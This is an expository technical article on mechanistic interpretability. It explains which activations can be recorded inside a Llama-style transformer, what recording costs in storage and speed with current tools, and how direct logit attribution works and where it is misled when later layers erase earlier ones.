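# What can be recorded inside a transformer language model: neurons, attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

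## How a transformer turns text into intermediate quantities

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes many intermediate numbers to get from the text to the probabilities. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record and study these numbers, and a research field called mechanistic interpretability has developed around this practice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the field studies how a model computes its output, whereas ordinary testing looks only at which outputs come from which inputs.

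Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights and a particular text, so they change with the text. The software normally discards activations once it no longer needs them.

Meta's Llama models are a convenient running example because they are among the most widely used models with public weights, and later families such as Qwen and Mistral borrowed much of their design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) chose them for the same reasons in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has eight billion weights and 32 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time).

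### From text to a first vector

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" makes five tokens, not counting the marker that Llama models add to the start of every text. A good model should predict "Paris" after the fifth token, "is".

The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds one row of $d$ numbers per vocabulary entry ($d$ is 4,096 in the example model):

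$$x_t = W_E[\text{token}_t]$$

Here $t$ is the position in the text. The vector $x_t$ is the first state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position and adds to in each layer. At this stage "is" has the same vector in every sentence, so the vector contains no information about France or about "is" being fifth in the text.

### The attention block

Before a block uses the residual stream, the model rescales a copy of it. Llama models do this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019):

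$$\tilde{x}_t = g \odot \frac{x_t}{r_t}, \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_{t,i}^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the normalization scale, $g$ is a vector of learned weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The vector (3, 4) has a scale of about 3.54. If every weight in $g$ is 1, normalization turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first, which Zhang and Sennrich suspected was unnecessary. The model normalizes only the copy that enters the block, so the stream keeps its original size.

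An attention block contains several heads, each of which can bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A head multiplies the normalized vectors by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = R_t W_Q \tilde{x}_t, \qquad k_j = R_j W_K \tilde{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V \tilde{x}_j$$

$R_t$ rotates the query by an angle that depends on its position, and $R_j$ does the same for the key. This is how word order enters the computation in a Llama model (the method goes by the name of rotary position embedding, or RoPE). The head then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into attention weights:

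$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

The $d_{\text{head}}$ in the formula is the length of a query or key. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for one position always add up to 1, and later positions get none. Finally the head mixes the values in these proportions and projects the mixture back to the width of the residual stream:

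$$h_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

This is the head output. In the sentence about France, a head at "is" that puts most of its weight on "France" would bring over whatever its value matrix extracts from the vector there. The example model has 32 heads per layer, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values, an economy called grouped-query attention. The block's total output is the sum over heads, and the model adds it to the stream:

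$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_t$$

### The MLP block

The model now normalizes the updated stream, with a fresh scale and a second set of learned weights, and passes the result $\tilde{x}_t^{\text{mid}}$ to the MLP. No information crosses between positions here. Llama uses a gated design called SwiGLU, which Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

$$n_t = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,\tilde{x}_t^{\text{mid}}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,\tilde{x}_t^{\text{mid}}), \qquad m_t = W_{\text{down}}\, n_t$$

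SiLU is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. Each coordinate of $n_t$ is a neuron activation, and the example model has 14,336 of them per layer at every position. If a neuron's gate is 2 and its other factor, from $W_{\text{up}}$, is −3, then SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3. With a gate of −6 and the same second factor, the activation would be about 0.04.

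Older transformers have one input matrix here and no gate, so "the activation of a neuron" is a slightly different quantity in them. A gated neuron also offers more places to record: the gate before or after SiLU, the other factor, or the product. The product is the one that goes on to $W_{\text{down}}$, whose columns each belong to one neuron. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, describe a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector, whose response sets how much of the neuron's output vector enters the sum. That sum, $m_t$, is the MLP output, and the model adds it too:

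$$x_t^{\text{new}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + m_t$$

That completes one layer. The next takes $x_t^{\text{new}}$ as its input, with the same equations and different weights.

### From the last vector to the next word

After the final layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}(x_t^{\text{final}})$$

This gives one score, or logit, for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. To continue the sentence about France, a program uses the probabilities at "is" to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model at the new position.

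Most of this design dates from *LLaMA* (2023), which combined RMSNorm before each block, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings, all already published by others. The open models in Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey that runs into 2026, remain strikingly similar in structure. The departure that matters most for recording is the hyper-connection, which replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *mHC* (2025) made the idea stable enough for large-scale training, and Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* lists DeepSeek V4 among the models that use it. Such a model has $n$ vectors at each position instead of one. Learned matrices merge them into a single vector before each block and spread the block's output back over all $n$ afterwards (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026). Recording just one stream therefore captures only part of what the next block receives.

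### Blocks that read and write

Much of the vocabulary for talking about these quantities comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It changed nothing in the computation and rewrote the equations in an equivalent form. Since every block only adds to the stream, the final vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added there:

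$$x_t^{\text{final}} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{layers}}\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} h_t + m_t\Big)$$

On this view, the residual stream is a channel through which the blocks communicate, and it does no processing of its own. Each block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Reading leaves the stream unchanged, and a block can erase earlier content only by adding the negative of that content, which some neurons and heads appeared to do.

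Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products, so each head's contribution can be studied separately. They also distinguished between a head's queries and keys, which determine the positions it takes information from, and its value and output matrices, which determine what information it takes and in what form that information arrives.

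The residual stream is crowded. In the example model, 458,752 neurons across all layers write into the same 4,096 coordinates at each position, which is 112 neurons per coordinate, not counting the attention heads. The paper developed its theory on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and it described the lack of MLP blocks as a major weakness. It also set normalization aside, on the ground that for any given input it only rescales what a block reads. The additive form holds for full-sized models too, but how much it explains about them is less certain, because each term in the sum depends on earlier terms through the normalizations and nonlinear steps.

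### Recording an activation and changing it

To record an activation, researchers attach a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point. A hook that only copies leaves the output as it was. The same hook can also put a different value in place of the original, and then everything downstream comes out of the altered value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect of such a change as

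$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $o$ is the original activation, $\tilde{o}$ is its replacement and $F$ is some number of interest, such as the logit of "Paris".

Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many texts, to test what the model loses without the information that was there. Activation patching replaces it with an activation from a run on another input. For example, one could record the residual stream at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is" at a middle layer and insert it at "France" in the original sentence. If the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", the inserted vector contained the information the later layers needed to distinguish the two countries.

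Researchers often combine recording with replacing. To measure how much information travels through chains of attention heads, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model and saved its attention weights. On a second run, they fixed the attention weights at their saved values, stored each head's output and added zeros to the residual stream in its place. A third run used the stored outputs instead of the zeros, and so on. Each run let information pass through one more successive head than the previous run, and the change in prediction error measured how much the longer chains contributed. Chains of two heads added little in that model, which the saved attention weights alone could not have shown.

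Zhang and colleagues warn that a recorded activation can be very large and still have no effect, because a later layer may cancel it.

### Features, directions and superposition

A recorded vector is a list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers describe what it represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The exact definition is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a working definition of a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict the presence of a concept and also to have a causal influence on it, so a pattern that only correlates with French text would not qualify.

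Many researchers further assume that features correspond to directions, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them, $x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its direction. One can measure a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. This works perfectly if the directions are all at right angles to each other, but at most $d$ directions can be in $d$ dimensions.

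Superposition is the storing of more features than that, at the price of some overlap. Suppose a model must keep three features in two dimensions. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\phi_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \phi_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \phi_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero then gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so those two features appear half as strong as they are. If all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

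Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces have room for many more features. Features in real text also tend to occur together, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) attributes the clusters and circles that researchers find in real models to such correlations.

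Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the three-feature example, every feature affects the first coordinate. But Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Whether single coordinates are worth studying depends on whether they form a privileged basis. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with identical outputs but different coordinates. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed that training nevertheless makes some coordinates look special.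 The MLP's hidden layer cannot be freely rotated in this way, because SiLU and the gating product act on each coordinate separately. A neuron there can represent one thing, but it may not.

Where coordinates are no guide, researchers look for directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them without being told what to find. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

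$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $a$ holds the strength of each dictionary entry. Training penalizes both the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty keeps most strengths at zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has coordinates. An SAE trained on enough vectors from the three-feature example should recover the three directions. Success on a real model is harder to interpret because these methods can find sensible-looking features even where there is no superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the underlying theory as useful but little tested.

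A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property the researcher has chosen in advance. It is often just a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, passed through a function that turns the sum into a probability. For example, a researcher might train a probe on residual-stream vectors from sentences labelled as past or present tense. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the vectors contain information about tense, though the model may never use it.

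An attention weight of 0.67 from "is" to "France" gives the share of France's value vector in the mixture, but not what that vector contains, how large it is, or whether it affects any later block. The other quantities that a hook can copy out, including the residual stream, are also incomplete records, so for each one we need to find out what it shows about the computation and what it leaves out.

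## What is recorded, in what shape and at what cost

A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the example model, computes at least sixteen quantities that a researcher might want to record. The table lists them in roughly the order the model computes them. $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and the storage figures are for 16-bit (two-byte) numbers.

| Quantity | Shape | One token, one layer | 4,096 tokens, 32 layers |
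|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before attention, $x$ | $T$ × 4,096 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Normalization scale, $r$ (one per block) | $T$ × 1 | 2 bytes | 256 KiB |
| Queries, $q$ | $T$ × 32 × 128 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Keys, $k$ | $T$ × 8 × 128 | 2 KiB | 256 MiB |
| Values, $v$ | $T$ × 8 × 128 | 2 KiB | 256 MiB |
| Attention scores, $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ | 32 × $T$ × $T$ | 256 KiB | 32 GiB |
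| Attention weights, $A$ | 32 × $T$ × $T$ | 256 KiB | 32 GiB |
| Mixed values, before $W_O$ | $T$ × 32 × 128 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Head outputs, $h$ | $T$ × 32 × 4,096 | 256 KiB | 32 GiB |
| Attention output, the sum over heads | $T$ × 4,096 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Residual stream between the blocks, $x^{\text{mid}}$ | $T$ × 4,096 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Gate projection, before SiLU | $T$ × 14,336 | 28 KiB | 3.5 GiB |
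| Up projection | $T$ × 14,336 | 28 KiB | 3.5 GiB |
| Neuron activations, $n$ | $T$ × 14,336 | 28 KiB | 3.5 GiB |
| MLP output, $m$ | $T$ × 4,096 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |
| Residual stream after the MLP, $x^{\text{new}}$ | $T$ × 4,096 | 8 KiB | 1 GiB |

For attention scores and weights, the third column assumes a text of 4,096 tokens, because each head has more positions to compare in a longer text. The last row is the same tensor as the first row of the next layer, so only one needs to be recorded. Recording software usually adds a batch dimension in front for the number of texts it runs at once. For example, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a documentation page for the widely used recording library TransformerLens, gives the shape of the residual stream as batch by position by width.

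### Storage

At each token, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates of two bytes each, or 8 KiB. Recording it once in each of the 32 layers takes 256 KiB per token, while the token's text takes only a few bytes. A million tokens would take 262 GB. Recording only one layer, which is enough to train one probe or one SAE, reduces this to about 8 GB.

Attention weights take more space because each head has one for every pair of positions. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one layer needs

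$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{GiB}$$

and the whole model needs 32 GiB, about twice as much as its own eight billion weights. Nearly half of the entries are zeros, because no position attends to later ones, but the usual format stores the zeros too. The cost grows with the square of the text's length. At 32,768 tokens a single layer would take 64 GiB, while the residual stream over all layers would take 8 GiB.

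The head outputs also take 32 GiB at 4,096 tokens, since each of the 32 heads produces a vector as wide as the residual stream. A researcher can instead record the mixed values, which take 1 GiB, and later multiply them by $W_O$ for the heads of interest. Another option is to store only the residual stream entering each layer, at all positions, and recompute everything else in the layer from the stream and the weights, though this takes more computing time.

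### Attention weights that never reach memory

Attention matrices of this size also slow down ordinary use. A straightforward implementation, called eager attention, writes the full matrix of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to compute the weights, and writes those too. Most current software instead uses a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does the whole computation. FlashAttention, the best-known example, processes the keys and values in small blocks that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and keeps only running totals.

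Take the earlier example of three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the first block contains the first two. After that block the kernel holds two totals:

$$e^2 + e^1 \approx 10.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 7.39\,v_1 + 2.72\,v_2$$

The second block adds $e^0 = 1$ to the first total and $v_3$ to the second total. Dividing the second total by the first then gives $0.67\,v_1 + 0.24\,v_2 + 0.09\,v_3$, the same mixture that eager attention produces. (Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far, to stop the exponentials from overflowing.) But the kernel never computes the weight 0.67, which is 7.39 divided by 11.1, because it no longer has the 7.39 when it reaches the total of 11.1.

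A hook therefore has nothing to copy. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists attention scores and weights as inaccessible under FlashAttention without modifying the kernel. One option is to switch back to eager attention, which makes the model slower. The small recording library described in *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) requires this switch for users who want the weights.

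Another option is to record the queries and keys and recompute the attention weights afterwards. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users. For the example model at 4,096 tokens, the queries and keys of all layers take up 1.25 GiB, compared with 32 GiB for the attention weights. Often much less data is enough, and a sample configuration for one of IBM's Granite models keeps only the last token's query and names 41 heads to analyse. However, the recomputation needs queries and keys after rotation, and a hook on the projection matrix returns them before rotation.

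### The key-value cache

Serving software already stores keys and values in a key-value cache. A model that generates text computes one new position per step, and later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the old keys and values stay valid. The software compares each new query with the stored keys. It discards old queries because they are not needed again.

In the example model, the cache takes 128 KiB per token, or 512 MiB for 4,096 tokens. Without grouped-query attention, it would take four times as much.

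The cache affects other recordings too. During generation, a hook receives one position per step, so the researcher has to join the pieces to get the $T$ rows in the table. Running the finished text through the model again without a cache gives the whole tensor at once.

### How other architectures change the list

The table describes a Llama-style model, and even there, matching query heads to key heads requires care because their indices can differ. When four query heads share each key head, query head 13 uses key head 3, counting from zero.

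DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress the information for keys and values into one short vector per token and cache that vector. They compress queries separately. According to TransformerLens' *block module* page, no single point in such a block contains the input that becomes the queries, keys and values, so the library omits the hooks for it.

In GPT-J, Pythia and some Falcon models, the attention block and the MLP both start from the residual stream as it was before the layer, and the model adds both results at the end:

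$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \text{attention}(x) + \text{MLP}(x)$$

These models have no residual stream between the blocks, and the corresponding hook does not exist.

Other models normalize after a block. OLMo 2 computes $x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{attention}(x))$, so the vector the attention block produces differs from the one the model adds to the stream. Summing the unnormalized outputs of all the blocks would therefore not give the final residual stream. In TransformerLens, the person who adapts a model can make `hook_attn_out` refer to the normalized vector.

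A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The router's scores can also be recorded, one number per expert for each token. An expert that does not run has no activations, so its values should be treated as missing, not zero. One could run it separately on the same input, but this would produce activations that the model never computed.

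Routers also make recordings less reproducible. A tiny rounding difference can make a router choose a different expert, and the two runs then differ by much more than the rounding error. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* attributes the unusually variable errors in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, to this effect. At half precision, the error in Mixtral's logits relative to the original software had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

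Storage grows in proportion to the number of parallel residual streams, so four streams of Llama's width would take 1 MiB per token instead of 256 KiB. Having several streams can also change what the hook names refer to. In a TransformerLens bridge for an ordinary model, `hook_in` and `hook_resid_pre` return the same tensor. For AltUp, a design that keeps a stack of several streams, `hook_in` returns the whole stack and `hook_resid_pre` returns only the currently active stream, according to TransformerLens' *altup_block module* page.

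### Research tools

TransformerLens originally came with its own implementation of every model it supported. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that each hook has a fixed name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. A user can run the model on a text and get back a dictionary of every activation, or pass a filter to keep only some. The fixed names let code written for one model work on another, but someone had to reimplement each new architecture, and any discrepancy with the original was a possible bug.

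Version 3.0, from April 2026, replaces the reimplementations with a bridge that wraps the original model from the Hugging Face library and adds uniform hooks. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0.

NNsight, another research library, worked on the original Hugging Face models from the start. This preserves their exact behaviour but also their inconsistent names. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. Dumas wrote nnterp to add common names on top of NNsight. Speed is little reason to prefer one research library over another, at least for a researcher working alone on one machine. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) found comparable times for loading models and for activation patching with NNsight, TransformerLens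 and two similar tools.

### Recording from a model in service

Recording is harder during live serving. An engine such as vLLM processes many requests together, so a single tensor can contain rows from many users, and the arrangement changes at every step. The engine also saves time with CUDA graphs, which are sequences of GPU operations that the GPU replays without going back to Python. Python hooks don't run during a replay, so using one means giving up the graphs. The GPU must then also wait while a simple hook copies data to the computer's main memory.

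Yu and colleagues measured the overhead of recording activations by running 500 chat requests from each of two datasets through three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on an NVIDIA H100. The models ran in Hugging Face's software rather than a serving engine. With seven hooks per layer, the overhead was 34% to 60% for plain PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% for NNsight. Their own system, DMI-Lib, had an overhead of 0.4% to 6.8%. It copies each activation to a buffer on the GPU and moves the buffer's contents to main memory while the model keeps running.

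DMI-Lib is still limited by the speed of the link between GPU and main memory. In tests that only processed prompts, enabling all 325 hooks, including attention weights from eager attention, raised the overhead to between 575% and 726%. A small set of hooks in the same setting had an overhead of 13% to 32%.

Recording can also change the output slightly. Yu and colleagues found that hooks on queries and keys changed the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM at 16-bit precision. A hook can force the software to round a number to 16 bits when it would otherwise have kept it at 32. The other hooks they could place left the output bit-for-bit identical.

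The same team found an earlier version of vLLM Hook nearly unusable in May 2026. Even at one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without it. Version 1, from November, builds the recording into the CUDA graphs. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as small but give no figure, so the May measurements are only weak evidence of how the current version performs.

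*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), also from November 2026, presents a library for running probes on live traffic. An operator writes a short file that specifies a layer, a quantity, the token positions and a probe. Only four quantities are available: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the final normalization. An inline probe runs before the model generates the next token and can stop the request. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and, by default, drops data if it falls behind.

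In a demonstration, Khatri trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments from GPT-2's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The probe scored an insult at 0.991, and generation stopped after one token. The probe was right on about 78% of held-out comments, so the demonstration tests the mechanism for reading activations and stopping generation more than it tests the probe's accuracy.

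Undercurrent's overhead was measured with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where any slowdown was too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs. When timed directly, eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. Steps on a GPU are much shorter. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 milliseconds per token on vLLM, and 1.28 milliseconds would be 18% of that. The actual overhead on a GPU could be quite different, because the probes would run at a different speed and copying data from the GPU also takes time. Khatri had not yet measured it. On vLLM, Undercurrent must also run without CUDA graphs, which adds further overhead.

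### One name, different tensors

Even the basic vocabulary varies. TransformerLens uses "attention scores" for the numbers before exponentiation, while Zhang and colleagues use "attention score" for the weights computed from them. The TransformerBridge page lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. The second equals the first plus $x$. In the library's block module, `attn.hook_out` is the attention output.

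The same hook can return different numbers depending on how the model was loaded, even though its name and the shape of its output stay the same. TransformerLens' old loader processed the weights by default to make them easier to interpret, while TransformerLens 3 leaves them unchanged. One of the old steps removed the average from everything that GPT-2 adds to its residual stream. For example, if `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` returns (3, 5, 4) for the raw model, it returns (−1, 1, 0) for the processed one. The predictions are identical because GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway, but the two vectors have very different magnitudes. A probe trained on activations from one version may well fail on those from the other. Users who want the old numbers from the bridge have to turn on a compatibility mode.

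A library update can have a similar effect. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple whose first item was the residual stream. Since then it has returned the residual stream tensor itself. Old code that takes item 0 now gets the residual stream for only the first text in the batch. If it then selects the last token, it may instead get the last coordinate of every token, with no error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. The checks that nnterp runs whenever it loads a model caught the change on the first day.

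The output of a Llama layer also depends on the program that runs the model. In Hugging Face's software, it is the residual stream after the MLP. vLLM postpones the last addition to combine it with the next layer's normalization, so its layer returns two tensors, the MLP output and the residual stream before that output is added. A hook that takes the first tensor, as it would have under the old Hugging Face convention, records $m$ instead of $x^{\text{new}}$. Both have 4,096 coordinates per token, so checking the shape won't reveal the mistake.

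Khatri adds the two tensors together and tests the result by running the same tiny Llama in both programs at 32-bit precision. The recorded vectors have to agree at every token to within one part in a thousand. With the wrong tensor, the error would be about as large as the vectors.

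## The residual stream as a running sum

The residual stream after any layer is the token's embedding plus the output of every block so far. After the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this sum has 1,057 terms at each position: the embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. A researcher who records all of them can work out how much each added to a prediction.

### Dividing a logit among the blocks

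The method is called direct logit attribution. The logit of a vocabulary entry $v$ is the dot product of the normalized stream with $w_v$, that entry's row of the unembedding matrix. If $c_i$ are the terms of the sum, $g$ the learned weights of the final normalization and $r$ its scale, then

$$\text{logit}_v = w_v \cdot \Big(g \odot \frac{x}{r}\Big) = \sum_i \frac{(g \odot w_v)\cdot c_i}{r}$$

Each term gets one dot product, and the dot products sum exactly to the logit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same operation as projecting a layer's output directly into the vocabulary space. Because the value of $r$ depends on all the terms together, the method takes it from the actual run and holds it fixed, so that it rescales all the terms equally.

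Researchers usually compare two candidate tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The relevant direction is then the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains.

Take a stream with only two coordinates, and suppose that every weight in $g$ is 1 and that the "Paris" vector minus the "Rome" vector is (1, −0.5). Three terms add up to (7, 1), which has a scale of 5:

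| Term | Vector | Contribution to "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1) | 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 |
| Attention output | (6, 1) | 5.5 / 5 = 1.1 |
| MLP output | (−1, 1) | −1.5 / 5 = −0.3 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 6.5 / 5 = 1.3 |

Without the attention block, the stream would be (1, 0), with a scale of only 0.71, and the lead of "Paris" would grow from 1.3 to 1.41. Subtracting the block's contribution without updating the scale would wrongly give a lead of 0.2. This example exaggerates the effect because it has only two coordinates and three terms. In a real model, removing one term out of a thousand usually changes the scale much less, unless the term is exceptionally large. Both figures also assume that the MLP's output stays the same, but the MLP had the attention output in its input and would have produced a different vector without it. This second problem remains in larger models.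 Direct logit attribution measures only the direct path from a block to the logits and leaves out the block's effects through later blocks.

Contributions can also be negative. In an example from the 2025 paper, layer 9 favoured the correct answer most strongly, and layers 10 and 11 reduced that answer's lead. The paper suggests that the late layers may have introduced confusion. They may also have been removing something an earlier layer had added.

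### When a later block erases an earlier one

Suppose an early head adds a vector $c$ that contributes +1.1 to the lead of "Paris", and a later head adds $-0.9c$. The method then lists contributions of +1.1 and −0.99. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who looked only at the first would think the early head was important to the answer, even though the two heads together contribute only 0.11.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a residual stream of 512 coordinates. They followed each block's output through the model with a measure they called the projection ratio:

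$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the block's output and $a$ is the stream at a later point. A ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91% of its output in the median case.

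The six heads could have been writing in that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values, but left the stream unchanged. The ratio after the block was now 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads receiving L0H2's output.

Across 30 text samples, L0H2's contribution to the gap between the model's top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' contribution. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute.

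Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts that make direct logit attribution fail. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". The method attributes a substantial part of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" to L0H2. But when the researchers replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text, its measured contribution stayed about the same, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. Its output favours "bottom" whatever the text. The same swap strongly affected four other heads with high attributions. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching. They studied a single head in a small model, so their work shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

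Later work suggests that partial erasure is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the vector that each whole layer adds to the stream for about 100,000 tokens. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions.

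Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1. But real layer outputs favour certain directions, and under a null model that accounts for this, a typical case is about three standard deviations from zero instead of more than six. An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution before the next layer received it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The fifty directions in which a layer's output was strongest together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The next layer cancelled some of these almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

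Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. For the digits "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a recording between the two layers would contain both the features that the next layer removes and those it keeps.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, but erasure may still happen in them. In GELU-4L, which is built like GPT-2, the erasure happened two layers after the writing and involved particular heads. An average over whole neighbouring layers could easily miss that.

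### Why single coordinates should mean nothing

A logit is a sum over coordinates as well as over blocks, so one could also attribute it to coordinates. In the small example, the first coordinate contributes 7 and the second contributes −0.5, for a total of 6.5 before dividing by the scale. But these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

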